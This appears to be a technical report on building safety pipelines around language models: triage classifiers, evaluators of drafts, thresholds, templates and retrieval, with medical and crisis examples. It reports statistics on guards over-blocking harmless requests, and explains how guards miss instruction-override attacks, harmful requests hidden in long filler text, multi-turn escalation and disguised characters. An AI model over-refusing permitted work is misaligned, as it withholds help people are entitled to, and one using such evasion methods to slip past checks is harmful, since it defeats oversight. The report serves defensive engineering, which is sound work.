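# Safety pipelines around a language model: triage, constrained generation and parallel checks of the draft

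## What the pipeline does with one message

A safety pipeline surrounds a language model with checks and restrictions while people are using it. Its first stage, triage, sorts each incoming message by risk and picks a route for it: a normal answer, a restricted answer, a fixed template or a human. The language model, called the generator in this role, then writes a draft within the limits of that route. Several evaluators judge the draft at the same time, and each returns a verdict, which can be a score or simply pass or fail. A decision rule combines the verdicts to determine whether to send the draft to the user, return it to the generator for another attempt, send a prepared fallback message instead, or hand over to a person.

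Safety pipelines have no standard design. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, traces a message through five stages: a check on the input, a filter on retrieved documents, dialogue rules, control of tool calls and a check on the output. Few applications need all five, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists the input and output checks as the most common. Other designs stop before the output check. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which classifies each message in light of the conversation so far, has a second, reasoning model confirm the flagged ones, and adds a crisis protocol to the generator's instructions.

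In this report, an evaluator always checks a draft before it is released. The hamel.dev article *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* instead uses "guardrail" for a fast check that runs before the user gets the answer, and "evaluator" for a slower measurement that usually runs afterwards.

### From question to answer

The published system closest to the full pattern answers patients' medical questions. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system handles one question, in which a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin.

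A small language model, Phi-3.5, triages the question into one of six risk categories, while keyword rules and a model check for signs of vulnerability such as pregnancy, age or poor access to care. If a message omits something important, the system can first ask the patient multiple-choice questions, for instance about how severe the symptoms are. A rule-based component then turns the category and the vulnerability into written instructions for the generator. For this patient, who has already mentioned her pregnancy, it writes an instruction not to prescribe.

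The generator, GPT-4o-mini, receives those instructions along with the question. It drafts a reply saying that doctors sometimes use aspirin in pregnancy, that it can carry risks for her and the baby, and that her obstetrician or midwife should advise her. Two evaluators, both running on LLaMA-3.1-8B, then score the draft in parallel from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for the risk of hallucination, meaning invented or illogical medical claims. The system releases a draft only if both scores are 2 or lower, and this one passes.

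A score of 3 or more on either scale sends the draft back to the generator with feedback, for up to three rounds. Nasarian and colleagues tested this step with deliberately bad drafts. One gave doses of two medicines for a feverish child and scored 4 on both scales; the rewrite replaced the doses with general advice and passed. Another approved of taking a grandmother's leftover oxycodone, and the system blocked it and sent a refusal. The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on what happens to a draft that still fails after three rounds. In the prose, the system withholds the draft, but in the pseudocode it returns the draft and also routes it to a fallback or escalation. Anyone copying the design has to decide which behavior to use before launch.

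The pipeline's aspirin answer also left out useful information. Both it and GPT-4o-mini's answer without the pipeline told the patient to consult her provider, but the latter added that low-dose aspirin may suit women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. That agrees with the guidelines Nasarian and colleagues cite, yet the answer scored 4 on their risk scale.

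CareGuardAI has no clinician in the loop. In *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for company use, classifiers check the draft in parallel. The system tries to rephrase or regenerate a failing draft, and a human reviews the case only if that fails. In *MATRI* (2026), a maternal-health assistant, triage answers crisis and urgent messages with fixed templates instead of generating a reply. The templates existed only in English, so users who wrote in another language received urgent replies in English.

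### What each stage has to go on

Triage uses the request, and sometimes the earlier conversation, before there is an answer. The generator uses the request and the part of the answer it has already written. The evaluators check the complete draft, which is the text that could do harm, but only after the system has used the time and computing needed to produce it.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows that a request and its answer can get very different harm scores. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a question the developer sets, here whether a text is harmful. The request "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, enough for a gate with a cut-off of 0.5 to block it. The answer scored only 0.03, and a second version of the pipeline, which scored the answer before deciding doubtful cases, released it. A request about how to stage a massacre for a TV show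 scored 0.41, below the cut-off, but the answer scored 0.64 and the second version blocked it.

A third request, about where to find people to shoot, scored 0.78, but its answer scored 0.01, so the user received the answer. The benchmark labels the request as unsafe, but whether releasing the answer was an error depends on the answer's content.

Jev judged the answers in this experiment without the questions. This is a weakness in some settings, because an answer like "yes, you can double it" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the person asked about. CareGuardAI gives its evaluators the question along with the draft. Builders have to decide explicitly whether to include the question, because an evaluator has access only to what the pipeline passes to it.

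### Why wrap a model that already has safety training

Developers train current language models to refuse harmful requests before release. In the survey *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, which has not been peer reviewed, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this training sets a model's default behaviour, while controls at the time of use determine how that default applies in a particular exchange. They say training cannot fully anticipate things such as changing policies and differences between jurisdictions. A health service that revises its advice on a medicine can edit a template or a rule the same day. Retraining the model takes far longer, and a customer who rents the model from another company usually cannot do it.

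A wrapper can also enforce rules that make sense only in one field. Nasarian and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 466 adversarial patient questions and found unsafe medical advice in 19.7% of the answers. Adding the triage stage's instructions reduced this to 2.8%, before any evaluator had checked a draft. Their definition of unsafe advice includes offering a diagnosis or naming a medicine without proper context. There is little reason for a general-purpose model to avoid either, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from giving the model rules it did not have.

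A pipeline can also log which check acted, on what score and under which policy, so that an auditor can review the individual decision. The large conversational assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) logs the trigger of every fallback and separates infrastructure failures, such as a timeout, from policy failures, such as a request for which no permitted action exists. Different teams have to fix these failures, and without the distinction, fallbacks caused by a broken server would look like the result of a cautious policy.

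The model's own training is still necessary with this pipeline in place. Bai and colleagues stress that runtime controls can be brittle and that attackers who adapt to a fixed detector get past it.

The same survey helps to place the pipeline among other methods. It groups controls at the time of use into three tiers:

- External controls treat the model as a closed box. They comprise context engineering (instructions, examples and retrieved documents), guardrails that inspect inputs or outputs, and decoding strategies that change the probabilities from which the model picks its next word.
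- Internal manipulations change what happens inside the model, by steering its activations, suppressing particular knowledge or removing components.
- System-level orchestration coordinates several models with separate roles.

In this scheme, triage and evaluators are guardrails. Constrained generation relies mostly on context engineering and decoding, though a builder with access to the model's internals can steer those as well. A pipeline that gives each stage its own model, as CareGuardAI does, also belongs partly to the third tier. There is plenty of research on the separate parts, but Bai and colleagues, who drew on more than 230 papers, describe pipelines that combine context engineering, guardrails and decoding as underexplored.

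### History

The stages come from different lines of work. Toxicity filters came first, as tools for moderating what people wrote to one another. A team at Google released Perspective API in 2017, and OODA Loop puts its traffic at about 500 million requests a day by 2021. Researchers later used it on the output of language models, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Guard models came next. They are language models trained to classify other models' inputs and outputs, and *SciTrace* (2026) cites Llama Guard, from 2023, as an example of this lightweight screening. Programmable toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, also from 2023, let developers attach filters, guard models and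 hand-written rules to a model in one place.

### Counting the errors

A check makes an error when it lets a harmful message or draft through (a miss) or stops a harmless one (a false alarm). Its sensitivity is the share of harmful items it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it lets through. To estimate how many errors to expect in a day, a builder also needs the base rate, which is the share of harmful items in the traffic.

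An invented example makes the point, and its numbers describe no real service. A health-information assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 show serious risk, such as a planned overdose or the signs of a stroke. The base rate is therefore 1%. Suppose that triage has the sensitivity of 0.92 and the specificity of 0.85 that Areias and colleagues measured on whole conversations. It then catches 920 of the 1,000 risky messages and misses 80. It also flags 15% of the other 99,000, which makes 14,850 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

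920 / (920 + 14,850) = 5.8%,

or about one in seventeen.

The flags would have looked far more reliable in the test, where psychologists had found risk in 499 of the 662 conversations. At that mix, the same two rates make about 95 in 100 flags correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, so a builder who relies on the share of correct flags in a test set with many dangerous cases will badly underestimate the false alarms in ordinary traffic.

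Specificity matters a great deal at a base rate of 1%. On a separate set of single messages, the same system reached a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.98. In the invented example, those rates give 120 misses and 1,980 false alarms, and about 31% of the flags are correct. That is 40 more people missed each day, but nearly 13,000 fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on what happens after a flag. The 14,850 false alarms may be bearable if a flag only adds a crisis line and a few careful questions to the answer, but they are too many if every flag summons a nurse.

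When a check produces a score, a threshold determines the verdict, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With its threshold at 0.5, the gate in front of the generator blocked "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59. A threshold of 0.6 would have let the question through, along with any harmful request scoring just below 0.6. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that the gate at 0.5 cut the share of 720 harmful prompts that were answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of 250 safe prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. The version that blocked only the highest-scoring prompts and checked the answers to those with middling scores answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the safe ones.

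In these figures, "answered" means that the user received something other than a refusal. When one of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe. The generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was small and refused few harmful requests on its own. With a generator that had stronger safety training, the gate would prevent fewer harmful answers but block just as many harmless questions. The safe prompts come from a benchmark built to provoke needless refusals, with questions such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. Ordinary traffic should contain fewer such questions, so the figures probably overstate how often the gate would block harmless ones in practice.

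Checks also take time and computing power. CareGuardAI takes 13.8 seconds per question on average, and Nasarian and colleagues concede that it may refer low-risk questions to clinicians unnecessarily, which adds to the health service's work. One way to reduce the load is to check fewer drafts. The selective version in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment sent 79 of 970 requests to the second check. Another is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computing handles everything and passes on only what it cannot settle, as in the three-stage filter of *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025).

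## Setting up the triage stage

Triage happens before the model has written an answer, so a builder has to decide in advance what counts as a risk and what should happen to each kind of message. It helps to choose the risks first, then the routes, how much of the conversation to read, the triage model and finally the threshold, because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

### Which risks to sort for

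Most guard models flag requests that a language model should refuse. A health assistant also has to detect when people are in danger, though their requests are often acceptable. Someone who writes "my arm went numb an hour ago and I keep dropping my cup" may be having a stroke, but the message breaks no content policy. The builder therefore needs a list of dangerous requests and a separate list of signs that the user is at risk.

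A classifier detects only what its categories cover. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier of incoming prompts that scores an insult aimed at the model near zero, because an insult does not ask for anything harmful. That score is correct under the policy of Astroware AI, the company that built the classifier, but useless to someone who needs to detect abuse. In the tests reported in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Llama-Guard-3-1B detected essentially none of the attacks. The paper's explanation is that the model's 14 categories do not include attempts to override a model's instructions. This probably explains only part of the result, because some of the test prompts came from HarmBench, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, and a later Llama Guard did very well on HarmBench in Astroware's comparison. A faulty set-up may also have contributed. Whatever the cause,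 a builder should run a guard model on a few dozen obvious cases from each category before relying on it.

Astroware wrote its policy first and generated the training examples from it. The policy has 46 parts, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, which divide into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, Astroware also produced harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. For instance, prompts about committing arson have counterparts about investigating a fire, and both mention accelerants and ignition points. A classifier that reacts only to those words will misclassify one prompt in each pair, so training pushes it to distinguish them by intent. The same method would suit a health service, where "overdose" appears in messages from people in crisis, worried parents and nursing students.

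The policy also assigns each harmful subject to one of four risk tiers. Chemical weapons are in the critical tier, where few related questions count as harmless, while self-harm is in the sensitive tier, where many do and false alarms are a serious problem. Astroware uses the tiers to decide what goes into the training data, but the finished classifier returns only a safe or unsafe verdict, a category and a confidence score.

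### How many routes

A new route is worth having only if it changes what the user receives or who sees the message. Many risk categories can share a route. Messages about self-harm and stroke symptoms may both go to a human, while questions about doses and drug interactions may both get a restricted answer with slightly different instructions. Each route also needs its own test. Measuring a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 real messages that belong on that route, and collecting them may take weeks if such messages are rare.

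The right treatment for a request often depends on more than its category. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) describes software that extracts up to thirteen kinds of signal from a request and combines them with AND, OR and NOT. The signals include keywords, topic, language, the user's role, personal data and attempts to override the model's instructions. Each combination leads to a route with its own models and checks. A health service could use this to give a restricted answer to a question about medicine if the message also mentions pregnancy or a child, and a normal answer otherwise. Simple signals take less than a millisecond to compute, and those that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds. To limit the delay, the software computes signals in parallel and skips any that no route uses.

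One message can match several routes, so the builder must decide how the router chooses between them. By default, it takes the matching route that the administrator has given the highest priority. The emergency route should come first, or a message about both a refund and an overdose may go to billing. The router can instead take the route with the highest average confidence, but this is risky for triage. A keyword match always has a confidence of 1.0, while a match based on meaning uses its similarity score, perhaps 0.8. The router would then choose a billing route triggered by the word "refund" over a self-harm route triggered by meaning.

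The triage stage also needs a rule for messages it can't classify with confidence. Astroware suggests automatically blocking requests flagged as cyber abuse with high confidence, and passing requests flagged as professional advice with lower confidence to a larger classifier or a human. In a health service, it is often better to ask the user a clarifying question.

### How much of the conversation to read

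Reading only the latest message is fast but misses anything that depends on earlier ones. For example, "How many would it take?" is unclear without the earlier messages. Liu and colleagues describe a router with a setting to include the conversation history. When this setting is on, one of the router's two methods for detecting attacks scores each user message separately and keeps the highest score.

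Once one message crosses the threshold, this method keeps the conversation flagged even if the next message looks innocent. Liu and colleagues present it as a defence against attacks in which every message stays below the threshold, but it cannot detect those, because the highest score is then below the threshold too. To detect risk that no single message reveals, a model has to read the messages together, as the mental-health system of Areias and colleagues does.

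Remembering flags also increases false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless ten-message conversations at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Errors within one conversation tend to be similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but specificity measured on single messages is still a poor guide to specificity over whole conversations. A builder can limit the effect of false alarms by letting a flag expire after several calm turns, at least for the milder risks.

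Long messages raise a similar problem because classifiers read a limited amount of text. If a classifier cuts off the rest, an attacker can hide a request behind pages of filler. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a sliding window, in which the classifier reads overlapping stretches of the text and flags the whole text if any stretch is unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about four passes with a window of 4,096 tokens, so Astroware intends this mainly for monitoring after the fact. The method finds a harmful passage anywhere in the text, but it can miss a request spread so thinly that each stretch looks safe.

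### Which model

The simplest triage model is a list of patterns, and the most capable is a large language model that reads each message and explains its judgement. A builder can also combine several. GuardChain, the cascade from *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, has three stages:

1. A rule filter looks for typical phrases and code fragments from known attacks. It takes less than a millisecond.
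2. LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, scores the prompt from 0 to 1 according to the words and letter sequences in it. It runs on an ordinary processor. The filter blocks prompts above 0.65 and allows those below 0.35.
3. Mamba-130M, a small neural network running on a graphics processor, decides the prompts in between, whose scores lie within 0.15 of the decision boundary at 0.5.

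The researchers tested LightGBM in two ways. In the familiar test, the training and test prompts came from the same nine collections. In the unfamiliar test, they trained LightGBM on four collections and tested it on prompts from the other five, of which 3,196 were attacks and only 100 were harmless. F1, the score in the table, combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and a perfect score is 1.

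| Check | Time per familiar prompt | F1, familiar prompts | Attacks missed, unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 49.4 ms | 0.968 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B alone | 48.5 ms | 0.974 | 34% |
| Mamba-130M alone | 24.3 ms | 0.960 | 2.5% |
| GuardChain, all three stages | 32.8 ms | 0.911 | 60% |

Only 1.9% of familiar prompts reached Mamba, so the cascade kept most of the traffic away from the graphics processor. But it was less accurate than LightGBM or Mamba alone, and slower than Mamba. The rule filter probably caused the loss of accuracy. F1 fell to 0.909 when the researchers put the rules in front of LightGBM, whereas an appendix experiment that paired only the two classifiers reached 0.97. For familiar prompts, the researchers recorded how many each stage settled, but not how many it settled wrongly. Anyone who builds a cascade should record both, because later stages can't correct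 an early stage's mistake.

The unfamiliar test exposes a deeper weakness in the cascade, which sends a prompt to Mamba only when LightGBM, the middle classifier, is uncertain. LightGBM gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it scored most of the new attacks as clearly harmless. GuardChain sent 20.3% of the prompts to Mamba and still missed 1,910 of the 3,196 attacks, compared with 2,307 when it had only the first two stages. Widening the band of scores treated as uncertain helped a little, with F1 rising from 0.478 to 0.573 when the margin was raised from 0.05 to 0.15. The researchers also suggest having Mamba check prompts that LightGBM confidently scores as harmless, though that gives up much of the cascade's efficiency.

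Mamba's result in this test looks too good, because the paper uses one trained copy of Mamba for every test, and its training data probably included the five collections that were new to LightGBM. LightGBM reached an F1 of 0.99 on the same test prompts in an appendix where it too seems to have been trained on all nine collections. A fairer comparison is Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model that the researchers trained on only the four collections. It missed a third of the attacks. A stronger model therefore helps with new attacks, but these results do not show that it solves the problem. Mamba also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the full cascade.

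Results were contradictory for text disguised with numbers in place of letters or with invisible characters. F1 was 0.94 in the main experiment but 0.43 in an appendix with the same margin. Probably only the classifier in the main experiment had been trained on disguised text, which would be a good reason to include such examples in training.

A cascade may not save enough money to justify the trouble at low volume. The researchers estimate $6.80 per million requests for Mamba and $3.58 for GuardChain on the unfamiliar prompts, based on measured times and Amazon's list prices. At 100,000 messages a day, Mamba would keep a graphics processor busy for about 40 minutes, and renting the machine for the whole day would cost about $24. A service of that size could run the better model on everything. Cascades make more sense with far more traffic or a much heavier last stage, such as WildGuard-7B,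 a guard model that took 418 milliseconds per prompt.

HaloGuard takes the other approach and uses one compact model for every prompt. Its smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters, and Astroware reports that it wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones across seven English benchmarks. The report's figures for the 4-billion-parameter version differ between two tables, with 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses in one and 3.5% and 9.6% in the other. Astroware argues that many of the misses are errors in the benchmarks, such as labelling "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, and that the smaller model's true miss rate is about 3%. Some of those labels do look wrong, but Astroware judged them by its own policy, so the corrected figure partly measures how closely the model follows that policy. Astroware also trained HaloGuard on prompts modelled on the training portions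 of several of these benchmarks. HaloGuard's lead over other guards is largest on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuard, and may shrink on a service's own traffic.

### Where to set the threshold

Each model and risk needs its own threshold. LightGBM performed best with a threshold of 0.33 for attacks and 0.15 for toxic language. The width of GuardChain's uncertain band also has to change. With the usual margin of 0.15 around the lower threshold for toxic language, the band covered every score from 0 to 0.30, and the filter sent 99.5% of the prompts to the last stage. The researchers suggest a margin of 0.05 instead. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each category, and Liu and colleagues allow a separate one for each route, for example 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool where false alarms are the bigger problem.

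If the score is a true probability, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold. Suppose that a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging a message with probability *p* of being risky is worthwhile when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 50, the threshold is about 0.02. Few classifiers give reliable probabilities this close to zero, particularly if half of their training examples were harmful but only 1% of real messages are. The builder has to check on real traffic that roughly 2% of the messages scoring about 0.02 are risky.

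The invented health service, with 1,000 risky messages among 100,000 a day, shows what is at stake. Suppose that its triage now has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 950 of the risky messages and misses 50. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 1,980. The precision is

950 / (950 + 1,980) = 32%.

Two out of three flags are false alarms. The service could add a second check for flagged messages only, much as Areias and colleagues use a reasoning model to confirm flags. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones:

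| | Risky messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Risky messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 950 | 1,980 | 32% | 50 |
| Both checks | about 902 | 198 | 82% | about 98 |

The false alarms fall by nine tenths, and the misses nearly double. A check that receives only flagged messages can add misses but cannot recover any. GuardChain's band differs because its last stage also receives prompts that the middle classifier scored as slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful.

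In this example, the second check removes 1,782 false alarms but adds 47.5 misses, or about 38 false alarms removed for each miss added. It is worth having if a miss is less than about 38 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true when every flag goes to a nurse and a long queue delays help for everyone.

The service can give all 2,930 flagged messages a restricted answer with the crisis line, and use the second check only to decide which 1,100 go to a nurse. The 48 people whom the second check wrongly clears then still get the restricted answer.

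These figures assume that the builder measured the second check on messages that the first one had flagged. Error rates from ordinary traffic would be misleading, because the first check has already misclassified every harmless message that reaches the second. The second check will probably clear a smaller share of these than of harmless messages in general.

### How triage fails, and how it shows

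**Indirect wording.** People in crisis may talk about giving away their belongings, and attackers may present a request as part of a story. A classifier that relies on vocabulary gives such messages a low score with high confidence, so staff who review the doubtful cases do not see them. In GuardChain, the share of prompts that reached the last stage rose from 1.9% to 20.3% when the attacks were unfamiliar, so a sudden rise in escalations can mean that the traffic has changed. However, a handful of new attacks among thousands of ordinary messages would not noticeably change that rate. A more sensitive sign is a draft that fails the evaluators after triage gave the request a very low score.

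*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests how well classifiers detect risk that builds over several turns, using 500 five-turn conversations that begin with an academic question and end with an openly harmful request. LightGBM flagged all of them, usually by the second turn. A simpler word-based classifier flagged 96%, but in 71% of the conversations it did so only at the last turn, so an attacker who stopped one turn earlier would have escaped detection. The conversations followed fixed templates and none was harmless, so the results could reflect a tendency to flag every academic question rather than early detection. In a real service, logging the turn at which triage first flags each conversation makes late detection visible. If most first flags come at the final, explicit message, triage is not detecting the risk as it builds.

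**Unfamiliar languages.** An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Astroware then translated both kinds into 46 languages, which only partly fixed the problem. In the multilingual results, the smaller model wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The test is hard in any language, but the false-alarm rates in the same table are much lower for English (22.1%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (22.5%).

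An overall average can hide this. If a tenth of the harmless messages to the invented service were in Hindi and triage flagged 68.5% of them, those messages would produce nearly 6,800 false alarms a day, more than three times the 1,980 expected from all users. The builder should compare the share of messages flagged in each language and have speakers of each language label a sample. A correct flag is also of limited use if the route's template does not exist in the user's language, as with the maternal-health assistant.

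**Requests whose harm depends on the answer.** Triage runs before the generator answers, so it can block a dangerous-looking request that would have received a harmless answer, often a refusal or a warning. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) measured how often this happens with models that accept images as well as text, counting each such block as an error. With the LLaVA model, LoD, a guard trained to recognise harmful inputs, blocked 63% of the requests that would have been answered safely and missed only 0.3% of the harmful answers.

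Li and Zhan then retrained LoD with labels based on the model's answers instead of its inputs. Unnecessary blocks fell to 11%, but misses rose to 9.5%. Their own guard, OutGuard, reads the model's activations to predict whether the answer will be harmful, and had 7.5% unnecessary blocks and 5.5% misses. It needs access to those activations, which a customer who rents a model does not have.

The 63% overstates the harm to users. Li and Zhan count a harmful request as safe if the model would have refused it, so their figures count blocking it as an error even though the user gets a refusal either way. Their test with harmless prompts that sound dangerous is closer to what users would notice. In that test, LoD blocked 88% of the prompts and OutGuard still blocked 58%.

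In triage, this failure shows up as a high share of blocked requests whose drafts would have passed the evaluators. The builder can measure that share by generating answers to a sample of blocked requests in a test environment and running the evaluators on them. If many pass, the builder should send doubtful requests on to the generator and rely on the evaluators to check the drafts, as in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's second version. Labels based on answers also go out of date when the generator changes, because the new model may comply with requests the old one refused.

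Conversely, a harmless request can lead to a harmful draft when the generator invents a dose or draws on a bad document. *HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that checking inputs alone cannot catch this.

### What a wrong route does to the later stages

Triage decides whether to block a request and often how much checking the later stages do. In the router of Liu and colleagues, a classifier determines whether a request needs factual checking, and the software examines the answer for unsupported claims only if it does. This saves time on poems and program code. But if the classifier mislabels a question about a medicine as small talk, the check that could have caught an invented dose never runs.

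Suppose that each of the 50 risky messages missed by triage leads to a harmful draft, and that the full set of evaluators catches 90% of such drafts. If the evaluators check every draft, five harmful answers a day reach users. If messages marked safe skip the evaluators, all 50 do. If those messages get a lighter check that catches 60%, 20 do. The extra misses from the second triage check add about five harmful answers a day when the evaluators check everything, and about 48 when messages marked safe skip them. These catch rates may be optimistic, because wording that misleads triage can also mislead an evaluator.

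The safe route carries 97,070 messages a day, nearly all of them harmless. If full checks run there and wrongly stop 1% of harmless drafts, they will stop about 970 a day. A builder may reasonably use fewer or faster evaluators on this route, and the checks for style or usefulness are the safest to drop. An evaluator should also be able to move a message to a stricter route, so that the first decision is not final.

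Relaxing the checks on the safe route also removes the best evidence of triage's mistakes. Reading random messages is a poor substitute: with 50 risky ones among 97,070, a reviewer would have to read about 19,400 to find ten. The service could instead keep running the full evaluators on a random 5% of the safe route. At the rates above, they would catch about 16 harmful drafts a week that triage had let through, and wrongly stop about 49 harmless ones a day, which someone would have to review. If the number of harmful drafts caught each week doubled, the builder would know that triage had got worse or that the traffic had changed.

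## Restricting the answer through templates, instructions and sources

After triage picks a route, the pipeline must make the answer fit it. Four restrictions work without access to the generator's internals, so a customer who rents the model can also use them. The table ranks them by how much of the answer's content they fix in advance.

| Restriction | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the model | What the user loses |
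|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Every word | Nothing | A reply to what they actually wrote |
| Approved documents | Which sources the generator receives | How to read and reword them | Any answer when no document fits |
| Required output structure | The fields and their format | What goes into each field | Sometimes accuracy, and anything that has no field |
| Inserted protocol | That the generator receives the instructions | Whether and how well it follows them | Little, if the generator follows it well |

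### Fixed templates

A template is a message that people write and approve before launch. The pipeline sends it without running the generator, so nothing a user writes can change its wording. This guarantee covers only the wording, and the builder still has to supply the template in every language the service supports, with the right telephone number for the user's country.

*Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* (2026), a preprint, describes a counselling system whose router sorts each message into crisis, clarification or ordinary therapeutic dialogue, using keywords, similarity to example crisis messages and hand-written rules. Crisis messages never reach the language model. The system answers them with a pre-written template that includes local emergency contacts.

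The researchers tested the system on 783 English counselling questions and 1,112 Chinese therapy scenarios. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 5, and the average safety score was 4.61. It fell to 3.72 when the researchers switched off the router. In the preprint, they attribute the drop to the loss of the pre-written crisis replies.

That explanation may be incomplete. A single reply can lose at most five points, so a fall of 0.89 in the average means at least 18% of the replies scored lower. Some of these may have answered crisis messages, since the Chinese scenarios include suicidal thoughts, but the preprint does not report how many messages the router classified as crises. The router also decides which other messages need clarification, so switching it off could have changed many replies unrelated to a crisis.

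The preprint also claims that no crisis can reach the language model by accident. This is true only if the router recognises every crisis, and the preprint does not report how many it missed. If a deterministic router misroutes a message, it will misroute that same message every time.

The errors it does report are false alarms, in which ten English questions triggered the emergency message. One came from a person who wrote about thinking of death but said plainly that they did not want to die, and another from a person who wanted relationship advice and had mentioned someone else's suicide attempt. There may have been more, because the researchers looked for false alarms only among low-scoring replies. They found none in Chinese, which could mean that the router was accurate or that it rarely reacted to Chinese text.

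A crisis message can disappoint people even when it is warranted. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and a third had turned to AI because they feared that other people would judge them. A template that only gives a telephone number directs such people to the kind of help they were avoiding. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that an abrupt scripted reply can feel like rejection to someone in distress, but it does not measure how often this happens.

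Current models also recommend help without a template when the danger is explicit. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, the simulated user began by openly stating suicidal thoughts, and 99.7% of the first replies recommended outside help. The chatbots differed once the user declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals.

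Replies repeatedly urged the user to seek help, but only 2% of these replies asked what was stopping the user. A crisis template therefore needs a plan for the next message, such as asking about those obstacles or handing the conversation to a person.

### Approved documents

To restrict the answer to a set of sources, the pipeline searches texts that the builder has approved for passages related to the message. It passes these passages to the generator with instructions to answer only from them. In the strictest version, the user receives the passage word for word. More often the generator rewrites it, and may then leave out a warning or add something from its training.

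*Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people recovering from substance use. Its sources include local support groups and recovery programmes that peer recovery coaches recommended. These coaches have experienced addiction and may know of services that a general model would miss. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, or the chatbot will recommend groups that no longer meet.

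For non-crisis messages, the counselling system retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and therapy manuals. Without them, its average score for clinical fidelity fell from 4.14 to 3.40. When it found no sufficiently similar passage, it replied "Insufficient local data to formulate response". This happened 43 times in the two tests, about 2% of cases.

Most of these messages covered too many subjects for a single passage to match. One person described an ex-partner who lied and borrowed money but was kind to the writer's disabled brother. In the Chinese set, most of the unanswered messages came from first sessions, where clients described their history, symptoms and risks together. Some of these clients had also discussed safety planning, so the system failed to answer people whose safety was already a concern.

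The preprint still reports zero system failures because it counts these non-answers as completed cases. As a remedy, it proposes a cautious, empathetic reply when the search finds nothing. A builder could also search separately for each subject in a long message.

### Required output structure

The builder can require the generator to fill in named fields, such as "advice", "warning signs" and "where to get help". A program can then reject a draft with an empty emergency field, or send each field to a different evaluator. The output is usually in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, and the list of required fields is called a schema. The builder can ask for the format in the instructions or enforce it by blocking any word that would break it.

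Neither method ensures that the content is right. A form can have every field filled in and still contain a dangerous dose. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a particular concern for small models, because keeping to the format takes up much of their limited capacity.

Enforcing an output format can cause errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately. Across three models, asking changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B but by 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, so builders have to test the particular model they use.

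The strictest format settings can prevent the model from reasoning before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems. Requiring valid JSON without specifying its fields had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. When the model had to reply by filling in a function's parameters, accuracy fell to 10% because it wrote no reasoning first. Few health questions resemble competition mathematics, but working out a child's dose from weight also takes several steps. The generator could write such an answer in free text and then put it into the form in a separate call.

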